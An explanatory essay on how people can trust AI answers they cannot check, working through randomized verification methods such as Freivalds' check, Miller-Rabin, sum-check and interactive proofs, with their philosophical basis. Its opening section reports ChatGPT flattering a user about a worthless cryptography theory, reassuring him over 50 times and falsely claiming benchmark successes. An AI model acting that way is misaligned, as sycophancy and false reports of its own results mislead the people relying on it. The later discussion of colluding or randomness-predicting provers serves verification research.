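# Trusting AI answers that cannot be directly checked: can randomized verification replace understanding?

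## Answers that the person asking cannot check

Randomized verification is a way of checking an answer without working it out again. The checker examines a randomly chosen part of the answer, or puts a randomly chosen question to whoever supplied it, and the test is designed so that any wrong answer is very likely to fail. Computer scientists have studied such tests since the 1980s, mostly for when a weak computer has to rely on a strong one. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given the tests a second use, because people get answers from them that they could not have produced themselves and often cannot follow. How far a passed test can replace understanding the answer is a question for both mathematics and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

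In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT an open problem left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, a conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The conjecture had stood for about 60 years. ChatGPT returned a proof, which Price described in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* as "what looked like a right solution". He could not tell whether it was correct. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted specialists. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, had once got stuck on the same problem. He judged the raw text so poor that an expert had to sift through it to find the argument, but the argument was sound. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that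 Barreto also had software translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and that it passed.

A year earlier Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, had also received mathematics from ChatGPT that he could not follow. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, recounts how a chat about the number pi grew within days into a "theory" of numbers that change over time. ChatGPT said the theory could break modern cryptography, but it was worthless. Brooks had not finished high school and did not know what the code he was running did. He had doubts, and according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time.

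Neither man could tell from the text which of these situations he was in. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, complains in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI-written arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the resulting condition *epistemia*, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and users feel they have an answer without having done any of the judging.

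In computer science, the *prover* supplies an answer and responds to questions about it, and the *verifier*, the weaker party, decides whether to accept it. Here the prover is usually an AI system, which may be mistaken or dishonest, and the verifier is a person or a simple program. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies these roles to a person questioning a chatbot. In its running example, an LLM has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts, and the organizer must decide whether to believe the claim. The organizer can check the schedule but cannot see how the LLM arrived at it. Asking the LLM to explain would not reliably reveal this, since a model's account of its own reasoning need not match the process that produced the answer.

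### Four ways to be out of reach

If the schedule gives a speaker called Lee a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, anyone can see the clash. But 300 sessions make 44,850 pairs, and to rule out every clash the organizer would have to find and compare each pair that shares a speaker or a room. An answer can be too long to check even when each part of it is simple. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, make the same point with a 50-page proof. Confirming all of it may be infeasible, but deciding whether one disputed step follows from the one before is often manageable. The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term *epistemic opacity* for processes whose steps the responsible person cannot survey in time. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, stresses that this kind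 of ignorance is usually practical and depends on how much effort surveying would take and how valuable the result is.

Checking an answer takes much less work than finding it for some tasks, but not for all. Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

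Lack of expertise is a different obstacle, and more hours of reading would not have removed it for Price or Brooks. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) gives the example of a student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it, and so may be unable to validate an AI-written argument that relies on it. It also observes that checking an answer takes less effort than producing it only where some bounded check exists. Elsewhere, checking requires the full competence needed to do the task, often on the very tasks for which people most want an AI's help. People cannot always hire someone with that competence either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers problems whose solutions cross so many disciplines that no single person could verify them comprehensively.

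Sometimes people cannot check an answer because the data they need are *hidden* from them. An organizer without the speakers' records of availability cannot check the schedule against them, however skilled she is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls such tasks "ideally verifiable", meaning that a checker could confirm the answer efficiently if given the missing context. Citations alone are not enough, according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), because users must be able in practice to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. In other cases, nobody has collected the data yet. Wei gives the example of a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a second to propose but years to test.

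Finally, there may be *no agreed standard* of correctness. People can disagree about whether the schedule is interesting even if they have the time, training and records to establish that it has no conflicts. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, the problem arises when nothing in the visible question settles which answers are acceptable. Having several acceptable answers does not cause it, since a checker can accept any of them. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims without an agreed standard from their model, admitting only statements with a definite truth value. That restriction is substantial, because much of what people ask chatbots for is advice, taste or judgement.

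### Grounds for accepting an answer

The most secure ground for trusting an answer is having derived it oneself, or at least having followed a derivation step by step. Lichtman and Tao did this with Price's proof and shortened it along the way. A person who cannot check the answer by definition lacks this ground, so the alternatives matter.

One of them is the source's *track record*. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) ties reasonable trust in an AI system to conditions such as demonstrated reliability, a fit between the system's strengths and the subject, and openness about its limits. Users are right to withhold deference where training data are opaque or the record is poor. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years for everyday tasks such as e-mails and recipes, but good results with recipes are little evidence about cryptography, and an update had changed the system in the meantime. Even a record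 in the right field is an average over many questions, so a source that is right 95 times in 100 may still be wrong most of the time on hard questions like the one the user is asking.

People also accept answers on the *word of others*, which philosophers call testimony. Price relied on it, and it served him well because the others were competent and had no stake in what ChatGPT had told him. Brooks tried it too. Four friends were enthusiastic, but they knew no more mathematics than he did. Google's chatbot Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if his theory were viable. When asked again in neutral terms a week or so later, it put the odds of such a discovery near zero. A verdict that changes this much with the wording of the question is weak testimony either way. The prover's word about itself is even weaker, and Brooks collected more than 50 instances of it. In an interview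 that Schliesser quotes, Tao observes that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately".

The remaining ground for trusting an answer is a test that a wrong answer would probably fail. Suppose that the organizer writes out every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If there are 2,000 requirements and at least one of them fails, the draw has at least one chance in 2,000 of finding a failure, and nothing in the LLM's output can lower that chance. One draw is weak evidence, but its strength is known in advance and doesn't depend on the LLM's reputation or the organizer's understanding of how to build a schedule.

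A test differs from scrutiny in having a known chance of exposing a wrong answer. Brooks's 50 questions were scrutiny, and a false theory could survive them all because each question could only produce another reply. In the benchmark that Marro and colleagues propose, rival AI models attack an answer and people rule on the specific errors alleged. That is far more thorough, yet they concede that an answer with no proven error has only survived scrutiny and may still be incorrect. It also matters who runs the test. A claim to have broken a cipher is easy to test by giving the claimant a message in that cipher and checking whether the plain text comes back. One cryptography expert did send Brooks puzzles of this sort before he stopped responding. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had told Brooks that their methods had succeeded on real benchmarks, and he mistook this further claim from the prover for a test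 result.

### What "trusting the answer" can mean

"I trust this answer" can mean several things, and a test could support one without supporting the others.

A *justified belief* is a belief held on good grounds, and it can still be false. Suppose the organizer compares every requirement with the official records and finds no conflict, but a clerk recorded one speaker's arrival date as a day too early. The organizer's belief that all the speakers can attend would be justified but false.

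A false belief is not *knowledge*. On the usual philosophical account, a person knows something if they believe it, the belief is true and justified, and they are not right just by luck. Philosophers disagree about how much luck is too much, which matters directly for tests with a small chance of error. But knowing that something is true does not seem to require understanding why. On most accounts, a reader who learns that a computer has checked Price's proof line by line can know that the conjecture is true with no idea why.

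*Trusting the source* concerns the prover. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, the expectation that something will work, and hold that trust adds an attitude which constant checking would undermine. Brooks came to trust the chatbot more than his own brother, without justification. By contrast, an organizer who has compared the times of Lee's two sessions is justified in believing that they clash and doesn't need to trust the LLM.

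*Understanding* is a grasp of why a claim is true, and it shows in what a person can do: explain the claim, adapt it to a new case, say what would change it. It too can come apart from the others. A mathematician may see the idea behind a proof, and how the idea would carry over to a neighbouring problem, while nobody has yet checked the calculations in the middle. She has much of what people mean by understanding, and she should not yet believe the theorem. (Some philosophers would withhold the word until the proof is complete.)

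### Rarely passing and rarely wrong

Belief also comes in degrees, and a *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence of 0.9 in a claim means being as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn with nine red balls and one black. The strength of a test does not by itself determine what credence to have in an answer that passes. If a wrong answer has one chance in a million of passing, it doesn't follow that an answer that passed has one chance in a million of being wrong.

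That does not follow, because a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, depends on which thing is given. It is how often the first thing holds among the cases where the second does. For example, a person who has been struck by lightning was very probably outdoors, but a person who is outdoors will very probably not be struck.

The probability that a wrong answer passes a test is different from the probability that an answer that passed is wrong. Suppose a prover submits a million wrong answers to a test that each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. On average one passes, and the error rate among passing answers is 100 per cent. If a second prover is never wrong, the error rate among its passing answers is zero, even though both face the same test. A verifier therefore needs some estimate of how often the prover is right before she can work out how confident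 to be in an answer that passed. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that, in their own method, the evidence a reviewer accumulates from passed checks is not the probability that the claim is true.

The one-in-a-million figure is also the chance that the verifier's random draws would all miss a faulty requirement if there were one. Chance plays no part in whether the schedule has a conflict.

Suppose a claim is definitely either true or false, and the verifier can neither derive it nor follow an argument for it. Her test passes a false claim with probability at most one in a million over her random choices, whatever the prover does. She runs the test correctly, and the claim passes. The central question is what this entitles her to: a high credence, a justified belief, a claim to know, trust in the prover's next answer, or any part of what understanding would have given her.

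## How a randomized check limits wrong acceptances

A randomized check can accept a false claim or reject a true one. The *error bound*, also called the soundness error, is the highest probability that a false claim passes the whole check, whatever the prover does. *Completeness* is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, defines these terms so that completeness is 1 and the error bound holds for every incorrect claim and every prover, including malicious ones. The probabilities in these definitions are over the verifier's coin tosses only.

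The conference organizer's random draw from 2,000 requirements has perfect completeness, because a schedule that meets all of them passes whichever one she draws. Its error bound is very poor, at 1,999/2,000. Better checks lower this bound without adding much work for the verifier.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, one pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The bottom right entry of AB is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50, and the whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a prover returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

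In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test C without multiplying A by B. The verifier tosses a coin for each column and writes the results down as a vector r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares what she gets with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by such a vector adds up the columns that have a 1 in r and ignores the rest. If C is correct, the two sides always agree, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. For the wrong C there are four possible vectors:

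| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The error is in the second column, so the check catches it whenever r includes that column, which happens half the time. A wrong matrix of any size, with any number of errors, passes at most half the time. Suppose C is wrong in some column, and keep the coin tosses for the other columns fixed. Changing the toss for the bad column from 0 to 1 changes the difference between Cr and A(Br) by the errors in that column, so the difference cannot be zero in both cases. The possible vectors therefore fall into pairs, and at least one vector in each pair exposes the error. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) also treats Cr as a sum of randomly selected columns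 to prove the bound of 1/2.

A bound of 1/2 is still poor, but the verifier can repeat the check with new random vectors and accept only if C passes every time. A wrong product passes k independent runs with probability at most (1/2)^k, as *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) sets out. With twenty vectors, that probability is at most 1/1,048,576. A correct product passes every run, so repetition does not reduce completeness.

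The check saves work only if the matrices are big enough. For 2×2 matrices, a single run can take twelve multiplications, while computing the product takes eight. For n×n matrices, Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, counts three matrix-by-vector products per run, or about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method of multiplying. At n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications per run, or 60 million for all twenty runs, compared with a billion. Faster ways to multiply large matrices exist, but the best exponent Wang reports is about 2.37, compared with 2 for the check.

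The verifier can also get a better bound from a single run by drawing the entries of r from a larger set. *Maverick* (2026), which is about checking the computations of a language model that runs on someone else's machine, uses a *finite field*, a finite number system in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work as usual. The standard example is arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after division by the prime. A wrong product passes one run with probability at most 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field F. However, checking the product of a matrix and a single vector takes about as much work as computing it. Even if the client checks every product, this shows only that the machine did the model's arithmetic correctly, and the model's answer may still be wrong.

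### Testing whether a number is prime

The Miller–Rabin test checks a prover's claim that a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. Unlike Freivalds' check, which needs a claimed product, it needs only the number. Standard methods are very slow for large numbers. According to Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Gary Miller found in 1976 a quickly checkable relation between two numbers that never holds when the larger is prime but usually holds when it is composite. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that, for a composite number, the relation holds with at least three quarters of the smaller numbers.

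To test an odd number n, the verifier picks a random smaller number a, the base. She halves n − 1 until she reaches an odd number d, computes a to the power d modulo n, and then repeatedly squares the result modulo n, stopping before the exponent reaches n − 1. If n is prime, the sequence must either begin with 1 or contain n − 1, because any base raised to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and only 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1.

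For n = 25, halving 24 gives 12, 6 and 3, so the verifier computes the 3rd, 6th and 12th powers of her base modulo 25. With base 2, these are 8, 14 and 21. Because the sequence doesn't start with 1 or contain 24, she knows that 25 is composite without having found the factor 5. With base 7, the first two terms are 18 and 24, so 25 looks prime. Only four of the 24 possible bases (1, 7, 18 and 24) are misleading, and Rabin's theorem guarantees that at most a quarter of the bases are misleading for any odd composite number.

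A composite number passes the test for k random bases with probability at most 1/4^k. For ten bases, that bound is 1/1,048,576, the same as for twenty of Freivalds' vectors. The test never rejects a prime, so a base that a number fails proves that the number is composite, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check.

Easwaran contrasts this with the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has found a counterexample among the first several million integers, and most mathematicians are convinced. But although this search has been far longer than ten rounds of Miller–Rabin, it has no error bound, because nobody can say how probable such a run of successes would be if the conjecture were false.

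### One bad line in a million

Random spot checks work poorly on a mathematical proof written in the ordinary way. Suppose a prover submits a proof of a million lines, exactly one of which is wrong. A verifier who reads 1,000 lines at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the bad line, assuming she never overlooks a mistake in a line she reads. To reduce the chance of missing it to one in a million, she would have to read 999,999 of the million lines.

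A single wrong entry in a 1,000×1,000 matrix is just as rare, yet checking with one random vector catches it half the time. This works because each number in Cr combines entries from a whole row of C, so the verifier doesn't have to pick the wrong entry. If a prover could rewrite a proof so that every part depended on every line, random sampling would work for proofs too.

Polynomials make this possible. Wang explains the idea with two people who want to find out whether they hold the same string of bits without sending the whole string. Each turns the string into a polynomial by using the bits as coefficients. For example, 1011 and 1001 become x + x³ + x⁴ and x + x⁴. These polynomials differ by x³, which in arithmetic modulo 17 is 0 only when x is 0. The strings differ in only one of four places, but the polynomials have different values at 16 of the 17 possible values of x.

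The same happens with longer strings. If two different polynomials have degree at most n, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n, which has at most n roots. The two polynomials therefore agree in at most n places, so in a field with n² elements they agree at a random place with probability at most 1/n. Two people with million-bit strings can compare them by sending one random place and one value, about 80 bits in all, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error.

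A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) applies this kind of encoding to a whole argument. The prover supplies long tables of polynomial values instead of lines of argument, and the verifier reads a few randomly chosen entries. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the 1992 PCP theorem as saying that any valid proof has an encoding that a verifier can check by inspecting a constant number of points, however long the original is. It borrows an illustration from *Quanta* magazine, in which a million computer scientists have dinner together and one wants to check the bill. She would ordinarily have to add up every line, but if the restaurant reformats the bill in the right way, she needs only a few queries.

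The verifier of such a proof first tests whether nearly all the entries in the prover's table fit a single low-degree polynomial, for example by comparing entries along a random straight line through the table. Without this test, a dishonest prover could fill the table with numbers that fit no such polynomial, and an error would not have to spread to other entries. The verifier then tests whether the polynomial encodes a correct proof. The prover must fix the whole table before the verifier chooses which entries to check.

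Producing the encoding takes the most work. Woodcock and colleagues write that the first implementations were very slow and that later ones were orders of magnitude faster. In 2022 they still found the systems limited to fairly small computations, mainly because of the work the prover has to do.

### The sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions one after another, and the prover doesn't have to write everything down in advance. The basic example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990 and which is small enough to work through by hand.

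Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The prover claims that the sum of g over the four inputs in which x and y are each 0 or 1 is 11. The true sum is 10, since g(0, 0) = 0, g(1, 0) = 1, g(0, 1) = 3 and g(1, 1) = 6.

In round one, the verifier asks for the polynomial g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is the sum with x left open. The correct reply is 4x + 3. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 7, which add up to 10, so a prover that sent it would contradict its own claim of 11 and the verifier would reject at once. To avoid rejection, the prover has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, say 5x + 3. The verifier confirms that 3 + 8 = 11 and draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. At 7 the false line gives 38, while the correct one gives 31, so the prover is now committed to the false claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 38.

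In round two the verifier asks for g(7, y) as a formula in y. The correct reply is 17y + 7, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 31. The prover needs them to add up to 38, so he sends, say, 24y + 7. The verifier confirms that 7 + 31 = 38 and draws another random number, say 20. At 20 the false formula gives 487, which is 83 modulo 101. She then evaluates g herself, for the only time, and rejects because g(7, 20) is 347, which is 44 modulo 101 rather than 83.

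The prover escapes detection only if a false line meets the correct one at the number the verifier draws. Two different straight lines meet at most once among the 101 possible values, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round. In the example, the lines met at 0 both times. If the verifier had drawn 0 in round one, the false line would have given the correct value, 3, and the prover could have told the truth from then on. Adding the chances for the two rounds gives an error bound of 2/101, just under 2 per cent. This bound holds for every strategy because the argument does not depend on which false lines the prover sends.

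Each round relies on the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at a random point of a field F with probability at most d/|F|. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) describes the lemma as central to all interactive proof protocols. Wang's formula for sum-check gives a looser bound of 4/101 because it uses the total degree of g, which is 2 because of the term 2xy. A larger prime tightens the bound with little extra computation. With 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, a cheating prover's chance of success in this example falls below one in 10¹⁸.

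The protocol is a very roundabout way to add four terms, but with 50 variables the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, and the verifier still needs only 50 short rounds and one evaluation of g. That evaluation is indispensable because, as Wang describes, a prover could secretly use some other polynomial from start to finish. Its replies would all be consistent, since they would be correct for that polynomial, and only the final comparison with g could reveal the substitution.

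### What an interactive proof can establish

Suppose the organizer's chatbot returns no schedule and claims that none can meet all the requirements. A single valid schedule would immediately prove it wrong. But if it is right, it may not be able to give her a simple proof, because nobody knows a form of evidence for this kind of claim, that something does not exist, that is always short and easy to check.

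Sum-check gives her a way to test the claim. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Her requirements turn into a polynomial that equals 1 for every valid schedule and 0 for every invalid one. Its sum over all the possible schedules is the number of valid ones, so the chatbot's claim becomes the claim that a certain sum is 0. (The prime has to be larger than the number of possible schedules, or a positive count could wrap round to 0.)

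In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved which yes-or-no questions can be checked by an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. Polynomial time means that her work grows like n² or n³ with the length n of the question, and not like 2ⁿ. The class of questions that can be checked this way is called IP. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir's theorem, written IP = PSPACE, states that the two classes contain exactly the same questions.

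Working out who wins a board game such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of any size, is a question of this sort. The game ends by the time the board is full, so a program can try every continuation in turn, reusing the same memory, but the number of continuations soon becomes astronomical as the board grows. (Chess on larger and larger boards, with no limit on the number of moves, is probably outside the class.) "White can force a win" means that there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is another move for White, and so on to the end of the game. The protocol turns "for every" into a product and "there is" into the arithmetic form of "or", and adds rounds that keep the degrees of the polynomials low. At the end the verifier has strong evidence that White can force a win, though she may not know what White should play.

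The theorem limits only the verifier's work. The honest prover in the standard proof needs exponential time. Czerner and colleagues point out that this is true even for easy formulas, because the prover typically builds the complete truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. For a formula with 250 variables, that is about 10⁷⁵ rows. Completeness means that some honest prover could convince the verifier of every true claim. As Gozon and Tian note, it does not provide a way to compute that prover's answers, and a model can learn to give accurate answers without learning to prove them.

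In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a better protocol for feasible computations, in which the prover also needs only polynomial time. Wang explains it step by step. The prover writes the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers. Sum-check reduces a claim about the output to claims about the values at two points in the layer below. The verifier merges these into one claim by asking for the values along the line through both points and testing a random point on it. Repeating these steps reduces the claim layer by layer to one about the inputs, which the verifier already has.

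### Certifying that no solution exists

SAT solvers are programs that routinely handle claims like the chatbot's. They take a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of its statements to be true, and look for a way to satisfy them all. If there is none, a solver can produce a *resolution refutation*, a proof that the clauses contradict each other. Suppose the clauses are "Lee speaks on Monday or Tuesday", "Lee doesn't speak on Monday" and "Lee doesn't speak on Tuesday". The first two combine into "Lee speaks on Tuesday". Combining that with the third leaves an empty clause, which cannot be true, so the three clauses contradict each other.

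Czerner and colleagues cite refutations whose certificates take up hundreds of gigabytes and, in extreme cases, hundreds of terabytes, far more than someone with a laptop could download and check. Their 2024 protocol replaces the certificate with an interactive proof for the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960s solving method. It made the verifier several orders of magnitude faster and slowed the prover by a nearly constant factor. But modern solvers are orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, so the protocol had no practical use yet.

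A successor, *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), handles arbitrary resolution refutations and encodes each one in three polynomials. One lists the clauses in order, and the other two record which pair of clauses each derived clause comes from. In a valid refutation, the list begins with the original clauses and reaches the empty one, and each derived clause follows from two earlier ones, which rules out circular reasoning. The verifier turns these conditions into an arithmetic expression that must be zero everywhere. She picks a random point and, with the prover's help, works down through the expression, much as in sum-check, until she has only three values of the encoding polynomials left to confirm.

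The verifier needs some answers from a prover that has no access to her earlier questions, because a prover with access could adjust its answers to fit. The protocol therefore uses two provers that cannot communicate during the exchange. In principle, these could be two copies of one AI model, as long as neither had access to the verifier's questions to the other. She also has to test that the second prover's answers come from polynomials of the right form.

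The experiments covered 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. On the larger ones, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional program that reads the whole refutation, and the prover sent about 1,000 times less data. The researchers estimate, by an extrapolation they call speculative, that 50 kilobytes of messages could replace a one-terabyte refutation. However, the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat had needed to find the refutation, and 16 formulas exceeded the one-hour time limit. The prover and verifier together do more work than a conventional checker, so the protocol is useful only when the priority is to save the verifier's time. Neither tracecheck nor picosat is state of the art, and the protocol cannot yet handle DRAT, a more powerful proof format.

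The implementation also omits the protocol's test that the encoding polynomials have the right form, and assumes that they do. Czerner and colleagues defend this by analogy with ordinary software, where someone who can read a solver's source code may trust it to output a refutation of the right type without trusting that the refutation is correct. The defence is weaker for a prover whose workings nobody can inspect. Even with the missing test, the verifier cannot confirm that two provers are independent. The researchers conclude that protocols of this kind offer safety but are unsuitable where security is needed, meaning they can guard against faults but not against provers that collude.

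### Whose randomness counts

An error bound holds for every wrong answer, including one that a prover has designed to pass the check, but only if the prover cannot predict what the verifier will draw. If the prover in the sum-check example had known that the first random number would be 7, it could have sent the line 35x + 89. Its values at 0 and 1 are 89 and 124, which add up to 213, or 11 modulo 101, as the false claim requires. At 7 its value is 334, or 31 modulo 101, which is the correct value. The prover could then have answered round two honestly and been certain to pass.

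The other checks fail in the same way. A prover that knows the verifier will use base 7 can pass 25 off as a prime, so Easwaran requires the verifier to choose the bases independently of how the number came about. Fixed checks on matrices have a similar weakness. If the verifier compares only the row and column totals, a prover can add 1 to two diagonally opposite entries of a 2×2 matrix and subtract 1 from the other two without changing any total. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) finds infinitely many undetectable errors of this sort in a well-known checksum scheme, even for 2×2 matrices. According to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016), extensive efforts to remove the randomness from Freivalds' check without making it much slower have succeeded only partially, for example by using fewer random bits.

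Asking a chatbot the same question twenty times does not give the kind of error bound that running Freivalds' check with twenty vectors does. The bounds for the vectors multiply because each new one exposes a wrong product at least half the time, whatever the product is and however many vectors it has already passed. A model that answers 51 because of some systematic error may answer 51 all twenty times. Any variation in its replies comes from the model's own sampling, and no theorem guarantees that an error will change from one reply to the next. If the replies disagree on a question with a single right answer, at least one is wrong, but agreement gives the user no error bound, just as Brooks had none after more than 50 reassurances. Varying the questions tests the model more thoroughly but still gives no bound. Gozon and Tian observe that a user who probes a model with follow-up questions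 and looks for contradictions may still come away with "very little idea" of whether the answer is correct. Having the chatbot run Freivalds' check on its own product does not help either, because the prover would then be choosing the vectors.

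## From an error bound to confidence in one answer

To turn an error bound into a degree of confidence, the verifier needs her *prior*, which is how confident she was in the answer before the check. Suppose a model gets one matrix product in a hundred right, and she tests its answers with random vectors. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. All the right ones pass five rounds. If a wrong answer passes each round half the time, about one in 32 of the wrong ones, or 309, also pass all five. So about 76 per cent of the answers that pass are wrong, even though the test rejects 97 per cent of wrong answers. After twenty rounds, all 100 right answers remain, along with an average of less than a hundredth of a wrong one, so an answer that passes has about a 0.009 per cent chance of being wrong.

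This calculation is Bayes' rule, which turns a prior into a *posterior*, the credence after the check. If p is the prior probability that the answer is right and e is the error bound for the whole check, then

P(wrong | pass) = (1 − p)e / ((1 − p)e + p).

The rule is simpler when stated in odds. A pass multiplies the odds against the answer by e. If the odds were 99 to 1 against and e is 1/32, they become about 3 to 1 against. The table gives, for several priors, the probability that a passing answer is wrong.

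| Prior that the answer is right | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 1 in 100 | 76% | 8.8% | 0.009% |
| 1 in a million | 99.997% | 99.9% | 49% |

The figures assume that wrong answers pass as often as the bound allows and that right answers always pass. Many wrong answers pass less often, so the table overstates the risk from them. For example, a matrix with errors in two columns passes a round only a quarter of the time if neither column of errors is a multiple of the other. If some right answers fail, the table understates the risk. If only half of the right answers passed all five rounds, 309 wrong answers would pass alongside 50 right ones, and 86 per cent of the passing answers would be wrong.

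A verifier needs surprisingly few extra rounds to overcome a poor prior. Each round halves the odds against the answer, so the number she needs grows with the logarithm of the starting odds against it. To get the probability of error below one in a thousand, she needs 10 rounds if the answer starts at even odds, 17 if its prior is one in a hundred, 30 if it is one in a million and 40 if it is one in a billion. Easwaran draws the same conclusion about the Miller–Rabin test, where each random base cuts the odds to a quarter, so half as many rounds are enough.

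Choosing the prior is harder than updating it. For primes, a natural starting point is that about one in 690 of the 300-digit numbers is prime. But Easwaran points out that very simple facts about a number change the figure. If the number ends in 7, the proportion rises to about one in 276. No such formula exists for an AI system's answer to a new question, and the system's record on other questions may be a bad guide. The logarithm helps here as well, because a verifier who can't decide whether the prior is one in a hundred or one in 10,000 can assume the lower figure and run seven more rounds. This approach fails only if the prior is zero, which no number of passes can raise.

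### Being unsure of a mathematical truth

It is odd to give a matrix product a 1 per cent chance of being right. The rules of arithmetic determine the product, so the claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false.

Bayesian theory makes this a formal problem, which Garber sets out in terms of bets in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. A person's credences are *coherent* if no series of bets at the corresponding odds would lose her money in every possible state of the world. If she is only 90 per cent confident of a logical truth, she should be willing to bet against it at suitable odds, and she would lose that bet whatever happened. Coherence therefore seems to require certainty about every logical and mathematical truth, a condition philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Garber finds this absurd. He thinks not knowing the first prime after a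 million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber's remedy is to give up the idea of one all-purpose language in which every logical relation is visible. He compares Bayesian theory to a pocket calculator into which a person enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, each as an unanalysed unit. "AB = C" is then treated like "it will rain tomorrow", as true in some of the states of the world under consideration and false in others, so she can give it any credence without exposing herself to a sure loss. Sentences of the form "A implies B" can be entered the same way. Garber requires that anyone certain of both A and "A implies B" also be certain of B, and he proves that credences strictly between 0 and 1 remain possible for nearly all sentences of that form.

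Garber devised this scheme to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his field equations accounted for it. On Garber's account, Einstein became more confident because he learned that the equations implied the anomaly. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, objects that solutions of this type have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence. A verifier needs less from the scheme, since it only has to allow her to be unsure whether a calculation is correct.

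Easwaran notes that it has a gap even for that purpose. The person must still be certain of every sentence, however long, that is true just because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine her basic sentences. A SAT solver's claim that 1,688 clauses contradict each other is a truth of this kind once someone writes the clauses out in full, but nobody can tell that it is true just by reading it.

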